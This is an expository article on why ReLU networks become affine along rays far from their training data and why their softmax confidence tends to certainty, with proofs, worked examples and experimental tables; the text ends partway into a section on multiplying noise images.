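# Why ReLU networks grow linearly and become overconfident far from their training data

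## Background: ReLU networks, confidence and distance from the data

A ReLU network is a neural network whose units pass positive values through unchanged and set negative values to zero. People use such networks to predict quantities and to sort inputs into classes. A network learns from a finite set of examples, but once trained it gives an answer for every possible input, including inputs that resemble none of the examples. Far enough along any straight line through the input space, the network's output changes at a constant rate, and a classifier built on the network usually becomes almost certain of one class. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved the result about certainty, under a mild condition on the network's weights, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

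### How the network computes its output

A feedforward network takes a list x of d numbers (pixel brightnesses, say, or sensor readings) and passes it through a sequence of layers. Write h₀ = x. Layer i multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights Wᵢ, adds a vector of biases bᵢ, and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, to each entry of the result:

hᵢ = σ(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), for i = 1, …, m − 1.

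Each entry of hᵢ is the value of one hidden unit. The last layer leaves out the activation, so the network's output is

f(x) = Wₘhₘ₋₁ + bₘ.

Training adjusts the weights and biases, usually by gradient descent. A loss function measures the error on the training examples, and gradient descent repeatedly moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Without the activation σ, the layers would collapse into a single affine function (a linear map plus a constant), since an affine function of an affine function is again affine. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is σ(z) = max(0, z). Leaky ReLU differs only for negative z, where it returns αz for some small positive α such as 0.01. Convolutional layers, the standard building block of image classifiers, fit the same scheme, because a convolution is a linear map whose matrix has many zeros and repeated entries.

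A network with one input and two hidden units is small enough to write out:

f(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 1) + 1.

For negative x, both hidden units are off and the output is 1. Between 0 and 1, only one unit is on, and the output rises from 1 to 3. Beyond 1, both are on and f(x) = 4 − x, which keeps falling as x grows, so f(3) is 1 and f(100) is −96. If all the training examples had x between −1 and 2, the value −96 results only from extending the slope that fit the examples near 2.

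### From outputs to confidence

In regression, the network's output is the prediction, and training typically minimizes the squared difference between prediction and target. Sarle (2002) explains in the newsgroup reference *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 3 of 7* that a network fitted well by least squares approximates the average target value for each input.

A classifier needs one more step. With K classes the network has K outputs, and the output fₖ(x) is the logit, or raw score, for class k. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

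pₖ(x) = e^(fₖ(x)) / (e^(f₁(x)) + … + e^(f_K(x))).

The classifier's confidence at x is the largest of these numbers. It is at least 1/K, the value it takes when all the logits are equal, and it can get arbitrarily close to 1. With two classes, a single logit z is enough. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts z into the probability of one class, and the other class has the remaining probability. This is equivalent to a two-class softmax where z is the difference between the two logits.

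Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and do so exponentially. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of about 0.67. Doubling them raises it to 0.87, and multiplying the original logits by ten raises it above 0.9999, although the ranking of the classes and the proportions between the logits stay the same. Scaling up the logits therefore moves a classifier's confidence toward 1, even without new evidence about the input.

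We can read pₖ(x) as a probability because of how classifiers are usually trained. They minimize the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is −log of the softmax value for the correct class. Hein and colleagues note that softmax is the right function to pair with this loss from the standpoint of Bayesian decision theory, and its values then estimate the probability of each class given the input. But the loss is an average over training examples, so changing the network without changing its outputs at those examples leaves the loss unchanged. The data therefore constrain the estimate near the examples. Far from them, the estimate depends on the architecture and the kinds of solutions gradient descent tends to find, although softmax still outputs it in the form of a probability.

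### What counts as far from the data

Extrapolation has several definitions, which classify some ordinary inputs differently. Sarle counts an input as interpolation if nearby training cases more or less surround it, and as extrapolation otherwise, which in effect includes inputs in a large hole in the middle of the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, define extrapolation as prediction outside the support of the training distribution, which is roughly the set of inputs that the distribution can produce. They measure it by the extrapolation error, the expected loss E[ℓ(f(x), g(x))], where x comes from a distribution over the region outside the support, g is the true function and ℓ is the chosen loss.

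A stricter-sounding definition uses the convex hull of the training set, the smallest convex set that contains every training point. Balestriero and colleagues argued in 2021 that in high dimensions almost any new point lies outside this hull, so neural networks are almost always extrapolating. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, agreed that new points usually lie outside the hull but disputed that networks are therefore extrapolating. He took classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer, and trained a second network to compress those 128 values into a few numbers and reconstruct them. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and most test images lay inside the hull in that compressed space. Closeness to training examples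 also tracked accuracy better than hull membership did. An ordinary test photograph can therefore lie outside the hull in pixel space without being far from the data in any sense that should worry the classifier's user.

The mathematical results need a more extreme notion of distance from the data, which is defined using rays. A ray consists of the points x0 + tv for t ≥ 0, where x0 is the start point and v is a fixed nonzero direction. (Several papers start from the origin, so the points are simply tv.) If every training input has length at most R, then by the triangle inequality the point x0 + tv is at least t‖v‖ − ‖x0‖ − R away from each of them. This bound grows without limit as t increases, whatever the direction. Below, "far from the data" refers to this unbounded distance, and the "far field" is the network's behaviour along a ray as t goes to infinity.

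Some inputs can lie far from the training data. A table of outdoor temperatures may hold values between −20 and 40 and later receive 9999, the code for a missing reading. Images cannot lie that far out, because each pixel has a minimum and a maximum brightness, so a ray soon leaves the set of valid images. Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to images.

### Three kinds of unreliability

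Complaints that neural networks are "overconfident" run together at least three different problems.

Miscalibration concerns ordinary test inputs, from the same source as the training data. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 80 percent of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. Neural networks are often too confident on such inputs. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a constant T before the softmax, which shrinks the gaps between them when T is above 1.

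Errors on unfamiliar inputs close to the data are a separate problem. Hein and colleagues, for example, trained a network on handwritten digits and then showed it handwritten letters, items of clothing and greyscale photographs. None of these is a digit, so every confident answer is a mistake, yet all of them are valid images with pixel values in the usual range. An unfamiliar input can also be a new combination of familiar parts. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a collection of images may show camels only in deserts, which leaves a gap where camels on grass would be.

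A proof can establish how a ReLU network behaves as its input moves infinitely far from the training data, but a finite test set cannot, because this behaviour is a property of the function along a whole ray.

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on test data and still approach certainty along every ray, because test data contain no distant points. Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because if the gap between two logits grows without bound, so does the gap divided by the temperature T. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored points, give almost uniform confidence across the classes far from those points. That is good behaviour in the limit, but it does not establish that predictions made with 0.8 confidence on ordinary inputs are correct 80 percent of the time. Similarly, a theorem about the limit of infinite distance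 does not by itself explain why a network is confident about a picture of a shoe, nor does that confidence confirm the theorem.

Adversarial examples, by contrast, are ordinary inputs with a very small change chosen to flip the classifier's decision. They lie close to the data, where the classifier otherwise works well.

### A minimal demand

Hein and colleagues argue that any classifier should, at a minimum, avoid high-confidence predictions far from the training data, because high confidence prevents safeguards from taking effect. When confidence is low, a self-driving car can hand the decision to redundant sensors, and a medical diagnosis system can send the case to a doctor. Ideally, confidence far from the data would be near 1/K, and the radial basis function result shows that some classifiers achieve this.

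This demand is modest in one way, since the classifier need not be right about anything far from the training data. But it assumes that distance removes the evidence, which isn't always true. Suppose a boiler alarm is trained on temperatures from 20 to 120 degrees, with every reading above 100 marked as a fault. At 500 degrees, it should be nearly certain of a fault, not 50% confident. Sarle notes more generally that knowing the true relationship, for instance that it is linear, makes extrapolation much more reliable, although still not nearly as safe as interpolation. The demand is most convincing where nobody has such knowledge, as with most images and most medical records. Even for the boiler, a reading of 9999 degrees probably means a broken sensor, and a classifier with two classes can express that only through low confidence.

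### Early findings

Researchers reported trouble with distant inputs long before ReLU became the usual activation. In 1990 and 1991, Kramer and Leonard reported that multilayer perceptrons, an older name for feedforward networks, behaved anomalously in a diagnosis application. Barnard and Wessels replied in *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers* (1992) that the perceptron was not deficient but was unsuited to that application, since some tasks require only interpolation and others also require extrapolation. Later papers tend to describe Barnard and Wessels's work differently. Xu and colleagues cite it, together with a 1992 paper by Haley and Soloway, for the failure of such networks to extrapolate simple polynomials, and *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) cites it for poor performance on simple functions. Barnard and Wessels's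 abstract, however, is about classifiers and largely defends them. Confidence became a prominent concern in 2015, when Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced images that mean nothing to people but that image classifiers assigned to familiar classes with high confidence. These fooling images had valid pixel values, so they are examples of unfamiliar inputs and do not test behaviour in the limit, but they made it hard to keep treating a high softmax value as a sign that the network had recognized something.

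### Shape and certainty

Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on samples of simple functions, including a sine wave. Outside the range of the samples, the ReLU networks' outputs continued in straight lines toward plus or minus infinity, and the outputs of networks with tanh, an S-shaped activation, levelled off to a constant, so neither type continued the sine wave.

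A ReLU network's straight-line continuation can be wrong even when the true function is a straight line. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) describes a test in which networks with various activations were trained to output the number they were given. A ReLU network can do this perfectly, since x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x), but training can miss an exact solution like this one. After training, the average error rose steeply both above and below the training range. Activations that had learned to be close to linear reduced the error somewhat, while sigmoid and tanh failed consistently.

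A classifier's user sees the softmax values rather than the logits, and these values depend on how fast the logits move apart. What shape does a ReLU network's function take far from its training data, and how does that shape affect the classifier's confidence?

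## Why a ReLU network is affine along every ray

Along any ray, the output of a ReLU network eventually becomes an affine function of the distance travelled. The slope equals the network's output at v, the direction of the ray, when every bias is set to zero. Both facts hold for random weights as well as trained ones, because max(0, z) is affine on each side of zero and multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

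### One affine function per activation pattern

Take an input x and record which hidden units are on, meaning that the value entering the ReLU is positive, and which are off. This record is the activation pattern at x. ReLU multiplies the value entering a unit by 1 if the unit is on and by 0 if it is off. Once we know the pattern, we can therefore replace the activation in layer i by a diagonal matrix Dᵢ of ones and zeros. With two hidden layers, this gives

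f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Multiplying out the brackets leaves f(x) = Vx + a, where

V = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and a = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

More layers make the products longer but do not change the form. All inputs with the same pattern share the same V and a.

A first-layer unit with weights w and bias b is on in the half-space where w·x + b > 0, which is the set of points on one side of a hyperplane. As long as the first-layer pattern stays fixed, the input to a second-layer unit is also affine in x, so the condition for that unit to be on also defines a half-space. Continuing through the layers, Hein and colleagues write the set of inputs with a given pattern as an intersection of N half-spaces, one for each of the N hidden units. This intersection is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. These sets are the network's linear regions, and the ones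 that extend to infinity are its outer regions. Each unit is either on or off, so there are at most 2^N regions, a bound that *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives for convolutional networks.

Not everyone defines a linear region this way. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions in use. Some go by activation pattern, and others only by the function, so that they merge neighbouring regions with the same formula. The difference affects whether a ray can return to a region. One of their examples is a network with two inputs and six hidden units that computes

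f(x, y) = max(−y, min(0, −x)).

The network has seven activation patterns but only three formulas: 0, −x and −y. Along the ray that starts at (−4, −1) and moves in the direction (2, 1), the output is −y until t = 1, 0 until t = 2, −x until t = 3, and −y again from there on. The ray leaves the set where f = −y and later returns, which is possible because that set is not convex. The activation pattern does not return, since the third and sixth units are on before t = 1 and the first, second and fifth are on after t = 3. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that regions defined by pattern are convex for any piecewise linear activation, and complained that much of the literature does not distinguish them from regions defined by formula.

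### The ray lemma

Hein and colleagues proved that a ray from the origin eventually enters one linear region and stays there. The argument works equally well from any start point x0. Consider the values of t for which x0 + tv lies in a particular region. Because the region is convex, these values form a single interval: if the ray is in the region at t = 5 and at t = 9, it is there the whole time in between. A ray therefore cannot return to a region it has left. There are only finitely many regions, and finitely many bounded intervals cannot cover all of t ≥ 0. One of the intervals must be unbounded, and the corresponding region is an outer region. (The proof in the supplement to their paper runs by contradiction: a ray that changed regions forever would have to revisit one of them, and convexity rules that out.)

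Let T be the point at which the ray enters its final region, where the network is Vx + a. For every t beyond T,

f(x0 + tv) = (Vx0 + a) + t·Vv,

which is a straight line in t with slope Vv. A kink is a value of t at which the slope changes, so every ray with any kinks has a last one.

Counting kinks directly leads to the same conclusion without using convexity. Along the ray, the value entering each first-layer unit is affine in t, so it changes sign at most once, and n₁ units cut the ray into at most n₁ + 1 pieces. On each piece the values entering the second layer are affine in t too, so n₂ units cut each piece into at most n₂ + 1 smaller ones. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, proved in this way that the number of affine pieces along any line segment is at most

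(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)⋯(n_L + 1)

for a network with L hidden layers. The length of the segment does not appear in the bound, so the bound also holds for the entire ray. Three hidden layers of 20 units each allow at most 21³ = 9,261 pieces, compared with 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) conceivable activation patterns. Real networks tend to have far fewer pieces still. Qi and colleagues note that, under standard initializations, the average number along a line grows roughly in proportion to the number of units.

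### The slope comes from the bias-free network

The matrix V in the slope Vv belongs to whichever outer region the ray ends in, so it may seem that we have to find that region first. The second property of ReLU makes this unnecessary. For t > 0, max(0, tz) = t·max(0, z), so the first hidden layer at the input tx is

σ(W₁tx + b₁) = t·σ(W₁x + b₁/t).

The factor t moves outside, and the bias shrinks by the same factor. Repeating this step in every layer gives

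f(tx; W, b)/t = f(x; W, b/t),

where W stands for all the weights and b for all the biases. On the left is the output at a distant point, divided by t. On the right is the output at x itself, from a network whose biases are t times smaller. As t grows, these biases tend to zero. The output depends continuously on them, so the right-hand side tends to f₀(x) = f(x; W, 0), the bias-free network at x. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) contains a layer-by-layer proof of this limit and relies on a consequence of it, that the steepest slope of a network is never smaller than that of its bias-free version.

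The far-field slope in direction v is f₀(v) for every start point. Since W₁(x0 + tv) + b₁ = W₁tv + (b₁ + W₁x0), starting at x0 has the same effect as starting at the origin with first-layer bias b₁ + W₁x0. After division by t, this bias also vanishes as t grows. Parallel rays can still end in different outer regions, with different intercepts. For f(x, y) = max(0, x) + max(0, y) and the direction (1, 0), the ray from (0, −1) gives f = t and the ray from (0, 5) gives f = t + 5. The second ray has one more active unit, but both slopes are 1.

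The bias-free network approximates more than the slope. Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory (2026), in *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?*, proved that the difference between f and f₀ stays below a fixed constant over the whole input space. Pass the same x through both networks and let eᵢ be the largest difference between corresponding hidden values after layer i, with e₀ = 0. Multiplying by Wᵢ and adding the bias in only one of the networks makes the difference at most

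‖Wᵢ‖eᵢ₋₁ + ‖bᵢ‖,

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the largest row sum of absolute weights and ‖bᵢ‖ is the largest absolute bias. ReLU cannot widen the difference, because |max(0, p) − max(0, q)| ≤ |p − q|. After the last layer this leaves a constant that depends on the weights and biases but not on x. Hertrich, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks*, had used the same induction for a different purpose. They wanted to know how many layers a network needs to represent a given function exactly, and the bound allowed them to ignore biases whenever that function is positively homogeneous.

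### A worked example

Consider a network with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = 2·max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 3) − 2.

Here both entries of W₁ are 1, b₁ has entries −1 and −3, W₂ has entries 2 and −1, and b₂ is −2. Two units have four possible on/off patterns, but the second unit cannot be on while the first is off, because any x above 3 is also above 1. That leaves three regions, the maximum that the counting bound allows for two units in one layer.

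| Inputs | Units on | V | a | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 1 | neither | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 < x ≤ 3 | first | 2 | −4 | 2x − 4 |
| x > 3 | both | 1 | −1 | x − 1 |

The output stays at −2 up to x = 1, crosses zero at x = 2, reaches 2 at x = 3, and then follows x − 1. The function is flat in the left outer region and grows without bound in the right one, so "linear growth" has to include growth at rate zero.

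The bias-free network gives both slopes without locating the kinks. Deleting the biases leaves f₀(x) = 2·max(0, x) − max(0, x) = max(0, x), which is 1 in the direction +1 and 0 in the direction −1. In the direction +1, f(x)/x converges to the slope 1, with f(10)/10 = 0.9, f(100)/100 = 0.99 and f(1000)/1000 = 0.999. The difference between f and f₀ is largest at x = 1, where f is −2 and f₀ is 1. This difference of 3 is well below the general bound, which is (2 + 1)·3 + 2 = 11 for this network.

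### Which networks the argument covers

Hein and colleagues' analysis includes convolutional and residual layers, average and max pooling, and leaky ReLU. The slope formula holds for these too.

- Average pooling, which replaces a block of values by their mean, is a linear map, like convolution.
- A residual connection adds the values of an earlier layer to those of a later one. The sum of two affine functions is affine.
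- Max pooling keeps the largest value in a block. The description of a region then needs extra half-spaces to record which value is largest. Scaling causes no trouble, since max(tp, tq) = t·max(p, q) for positive t.
- Leaky ReLU puts α instead of 0 in the matrices Dᵢ.
- Batch normalization shifts and rescales the values of each unit using means and variances computed over batches of training examples. In ordinary use after training these statistics are frozen, and Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, point out that the operation then reduces to an affine map. To get f₀, one has to remove the constant shift and keep the rescaling.

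The ray lemma covers slightly more activations than the slope formula. For example, hard tanh returns z between −1 and 1 and clips everything outside that range. It is piecewise linear, so a network built from it still has finitely many convex regions and a last kink on every ray that has kinks. But hard tanh is not positively homogeneous, so the slope formula does not apply. The hidden values stay bounded, so the far-field slope is zero in every direction, regardless of the bias-free network's output.

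The argument does not cover smooth activations such as tanh, because they have no affine pieces. Some still approach straight lines far away, but that needs separate analysis. The argument also does not cover layer normalization or attention, because their outputs are not affine in x even when every ReLU keeps its state. Layer normalization divides a layer's values by their standard deviation, which changes with the input. Attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions in a sequence, multiplies quantities computed from the input by weights also computed from the input.

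Transformers normally contain both of these operations. The layers in front of a feedforward block can turn a straight path in the original input into a curved or bounded path by the time it reaches the block. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that a transformer remains subject to the same region geometry because every block ends in a feedforward network, but the ray lemma does not support this for the transformer as a whole. Their own claim that outputs diverge is limited to regression networks without normalization.

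### The last kink can be anywhere

The ray lemma shows that a last kink exists but does not limit how far away it is. Replacing the 3 in the worked example with any number c above 1 moves the last kink to c, which could be a million, but the bias-free network is still max(0, x). If c is 3 and all the training inputs lie below 2.5, the network has slope 2 at the edge of the data and slope 1 beyond 3. The second unit is off on every training example, so the kink at 3 has no effect on the training loss.

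A ReLU network has outer regions that extend indefinitely because its number of regions is finite, with or without data. Rocha and colleagues give a different, common explanation: these regions extend indefinitely because no data points exist outside the training domain to prompt further boundaries, so the network continues whatever affine function it had at the edge of the data. But the network keeps its slope from the edge only if the last kink lies inside the data, which has to be shown separately.

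With two or more inputs, there is usually no single distance beyond which the network is affine along every ray. For example, the function max(0, y − 1) on the plane has a kink along the line y = 1. A ray from the origin at an angle θ above the horizontal axis crosses that line at distance 1/sin θ, which is 2 at 30 degrees and about 57 at one degree. This distance grows without bound as θ approaches zero.

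We can compute the last kink for a given network and ray. Qi and colleagues describe a procedure that goes through the layers in order, solves for the points where each unit switches, and splits the interval there. They apply it to bounded segments, but the same equations work on an unbounded final piece. Handling one ray is much easier than mapping the whole input space, since Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting all the regions is intractable under standard assumptions, even with one hidden layer.

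Ebrahim and colleagues give a practical example of how far out kinks can lie. Their 18,273-parameter network scores a 6 × 6 grid of numbers that measure how badly a medical risk model fits its data. When the risk model is correct, each number is typically around 1 in size. As the number of patients grows, a fixed misfit pushes the grid outward along a nearly fixed direction, so the sign of f₀ in that direction determines whether the test will eventually detect the misfit. The researchers compared f₀ with slopes measured along five directions. The two agreed to within 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ between t = 2,000 and 4,000, and to within 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ between one and two million, past every kink. The larger discrepancy is far above rounding error, which suggests that at least one ray still had a kink beyond t = 2,000.

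None of these derivations uses the training data or the loss, so they don't show whether training tends to leave the last kink near the data. That depends on gradient descent, and neural tangent kernel theory gives a partial answer for very wide networks.

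## Why confidence tends to certainty

Past the last kink on a ray, every logit of a ReLU classifier changes linearly with the distance t, and so does the gap between any two logits. If one logit has a larger slope than all the others, the gap between it and each of them grows without limit, so the softmax confidence tends to 1. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in almost every direction, as long as the slopes differ between classes.

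### The theorem and its proof

On each linear region, a ReLU network with K logits computes Vx + a, where V has one row for each class. The theorem applies when V has no two identical rows in any region. Then, for almost every input x, there is a class whose softmax value at tx tends to 1 as t grows. So for any ε > 0, the network's confidence at some multiple of x is at least 1 − ε.

By the ray lemma, the points tx eventually stay in one outer region as t grows, so V and a are fixed. The logit of class k then has slope vₖ·x in t, where vₖ is row k of V. Two classes k and l have equal slopes only if (vₖ − vₗ)·x = 0. If the two rows differ, this equation describes a hyperplane through the origin. A network has finitely many regions and pairs of classes, so the inputs that could produce a tie, which "almost every" excludes, lie on finitely many hyperplanes with zero total volume.

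For any other x, one class has the largest slope. Call it the winner, and divide the top and bottom of its softmax fraction by its own exponential. Its probability at distance t becomes

p(t) = 1 / (1 + Σₗ exp(−(gₗt + cₗ))),

where the sum runs over the other classes, gₗ is the winner's lead in slope over class l, and cₗ is its lead in intercept. Every gₗ is positive, so every term in the sum tends to 0 and p(t) tends to 1.

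The slopes in direction v are the K entries of f₀(v), where f₀ is the bias-free network. Along a ray in that direction, the network therefore becomes certain of the class with the largest entry, wherever the ray starts. For example, parallel rays from a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog end in certainty about the same class.

This also shows that the theorem assumes more than it needs. Identical rows don't affect the result if they occur in regions where the ray does not end, or belong to classes that don't have the largest logit. It is enough that f₀(v) has a unique largest entry, and this condition is also necessary. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, proved that confidence can tend to 1 only if the winning logit's lead over every other logit tends to infinity.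 But two logits with equal slopes stay a constant distance apart.

The theorem, like the ray lemma, holds for random weights as well as trained ones, so certainty far from the data is not evidence that the network has learned anything about the inputs there.

### How fast the remaining probability shrinks

Let g be the difference between the winning class's slope and the next-largest slope. For large t, the total probability of the other classes is roughly a constant times e^(−gt), so it falls by a factor of ten each time t increases by about 2.3/g.

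The network from the worked example, f(x) = 2·max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 3) − 2, becomes a two-class classifier if we feed its output to the sigmoid. The confidence is then the sigmoid of |f(x)|.

| x | f(x) | Confidence | Probability of the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | −2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.9999 | 0.00012 |

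When x is above 3, the slope is 1, so each extra unit of x divides the odds of the other class by e, about 2.7. At x = 100, the other class has a probability of about 10⁻⁴³. 32-bit arithmetic already rounds the confidence to exactly 1 at x = 18.

To the left of 1, the confidence is 0.881 everywhere. The logits in the two-class softmax are f(x) and 0, and both rows of V are zero on that region, so the premise fails. The network is still asymptotically overconfident, since 0.881 is well above 1/2 and one would want near-uniform confidence there. For confidence to tend to 1/K, all K logits would have to share the same slope and the same intercept.

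The formula describes only the final linear piece of the ray, and confidence can fall before it rises. The first network in the background section, 2·max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 1) + 1, gives its positive class a probability of 0.953 at x = 1. The output then falls to zero at x = 4, where the confidence is 0.5. At x = 10, the classifier gives the negative class a probability of 0.998. Far from the training data, the predicted class may therefore differ from the class of the nearest training examples.

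### Identical rows

Hein and colleagues call their premise very weak. They find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it unless the network's output is constant, and they say nobody knows how to enforce a violation during training.

The worked example with two hidden units violates this condition because both units are off for inputs below 1. Whenever every unit in the last hidden layer is off, the logits are constant and all rows of V are zero. *Local and global topological complexity measures of ReLU neural network functions* (2022) shows that in a random network with one output and n units in the last hidden layer, the region around any given input is flat with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ. Flipping the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias switches it from on to off, and under the usual symmetric distributions both versions are equally likely. All n units are therefore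 off together with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

That is a quarter for two units, about one in a thousand for ten, and about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for 128. This lower bound applies only at initialization, and training could make flat regions more or less common. Still, it suggests the premise is safe for classifiers with a wide last layer and doubtful for very small ones.

### Exceptional directions

Even when all rows differ, classes tie for the largest slope along certain directions, which run parallel to a decision boundary, the surface on which two classes are equally likely. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) plotted the effect for a small classifier trained on two interlocking half-moons of points in the plane. Confidence was constant over large open-ended areas, except in bands that followed the decision boundaries outward.

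The single logit f(x, y) = y shows how little of the input space such a band covers far from the origin. The boundary is the horizontal axis, where the confidence is 0.5 at any distance. A confidence of 99.9 percent requires a logit of 6.9. A ray from the origin reaches that logit at distance 6.9 if it points straight up, and at a distance of about 396 if it points one degree above the axis. The band of lower confidence has the same width everywhere, so it covers a smaller share of the directions as the distance grows, and only 0.4 percent of a circle of radius 1,000. A faraway input therefore gets an appropriately low confidence only if it happens to lie near the boundary.

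### When only some inputs grow

In practice, inputs far from the training data are often extreme in only one feature, such as a reading from a faulty sensor or a date much later than those in the training set. Scaling one feature while holding the others fixed moves the input parallel to a coordinate axis. There are only finitely many of these directions, so a result that holds for almost every direction may not hold for any of them.

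Ulmer and Cinà proved a version for this case. Confidence tends to 1 if V has no zero entries in the region where the ray ends and the column of V that belongs to the growing feature has no repeated entries. That column contains the slopes of the logits in that direction. The condition on zeros is stricter than necessary. In the worked example, the column to the right of x = 3 is (1, 0), which contains a zero, yet confidence still tends to 1. In one of their plots of the half-moon classifier, about 6.3 percent of the points had a V with a zero entry, all of them in one outer region. Their proof does not apply to these points, but confidence may well tend to 1 at many of them.

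Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, extended the theorem to growth in any subset of the inputs. They treat the fixed inputs as part of the first layer's bias, which leaves a smaller network whose inputs all grow, and apply the original theorem to it. But they assume that the rows are distinct only for the full network, and the theorem needs this to be true of the smaller one. For example, a classifier with inputs x and s and logits x and 0 has distinct rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), yet increasing s does not change the logits. The corollary holds if the rows differ in the columns of the growing inputs.

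Their application is a good test because the growing input is time, which has no upper limit. One of their networks, trained on brain scans from 2005 to 2008, used a scan and its date to classify people as normal, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease. Its expected calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy, was 0.10 on other scans from the training years, 0.52 on scans from 2016 to 2022, and 0.55 on scans from 2023 to 2025, though there were only 11 scans in the last group. A score that combines precision and recall over the three categories fell from 49 to 6 percent. Much of the increase in calibration error therefore comes from accuracy falling without a matching drop in confidence.

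Hoffmann and Klein conclude that the limiting behaviour already appears within a few years of the training period. Their simulated data support a weaker claim, that the network becomes far too confident but not certain. Outside the training period, a network that also used each patient's history had an accuracy of 14 percent and a calibration error of 0.64. The calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and average accuracy, so the average confidence was at most 78 percent.

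### Temperature and rejection thresholds

Temperature scaling only delays certainty. Dividing the logits by T also divides every slope by T, so the remaining probability shrinks like e^(−gt/T) instead of e^(−gt) and takes T times the distance to fall by the same factor. In the worked example, T = 2 lowers the confidence at x = 10 from 0.9999 to 0.989, and the confidence reaches 0.9999 at x = 19.

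A fitted temperature can even raise confidence on unfamiliar inputs, because people choose T to match confidence to accuracy on data like the training set. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) fitted a temperature for a classifier of handwritten digits. This raised its average confidence from 99.2 to 99.5 percent on test digits and from 82 to 88 percent on handwritten letters.

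They also tested temperature scaling far from the data, on random noise images with every pixel multiplied by 2,000. Across four image classifiers, average confidence on this noise ranged from 98.7 to 100 percent without temperature scaling and from 98.4 to 100 percent with it.

Rejecting inputs whose confidence is below a threshold fails for a similar reason. Confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray, so for any threshold below 1, the classifier accepts every input that is far enough out. Rashid and colleagues set the threshold for each of five image classifiers so that 95 percent of genuine test images passed. When they tested noise images multiplied by 10,000, between 99.4 and 100 percent passed.

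Noise images all point in similar directions because every pixel value is positive. With hundreds of pixels, the angle between a uniform noise image and a plain grey one is almost always close to 30 degrees. Scaling noise images therefore tests only a narrow range of directions. Rashid and colleagues also started from a noise image and moved 10,000 units in a random direction, and at least 99.7 percent of these inputs passed the threshold. This is better evidence for "almost every direction" than scaling alone.

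Hein and colleagues use the theorem to draw the broader conclusion that no technique working on the classifier's output can identify these inputs. This is right for a fixed temperature or a minimum confidence, but raw logits contain more information than the softmax values. Logits grow in proportion to distance, so a rule that rejects logits much larger than any in the training set would catch very distant inputs, as would a check that each input value lies within its usual range. In Kristiadi and colleagues' four classifiers, a genuine test image had higher confidence than a scaled noise image in at most 12 percent of pairs, so unusually high confidence was also a warning sign. Such rules fail for inputs closer to the training data, because an input's logits and confidence pass through the range that is normal for real data as it moves outward.

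### Multiplying noise until the classifier is certain

The theorem guarantees that some multiple of almost any input gets a confidence of 99.9 percent, but it does not give the size of that multiple. To measure it, Hein and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on four sets of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), and small photographs in 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). For each classifier, they generated 10,000 images of uniform random noise, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and searched for the smallest factor of at least 1 that raised the confidence to 99.9 percent when they multiplied the image by it.

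| Training images | Median factor | Pixel values above 1 at that factor | Images with over 95% confidence after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 33% | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 96% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 88% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 90% | 99.8% |

The third column follows from the second because multiplying uniform noise by α raises a fraction 1 − 1/α of the values above 1. The last column comes from a further step described below.

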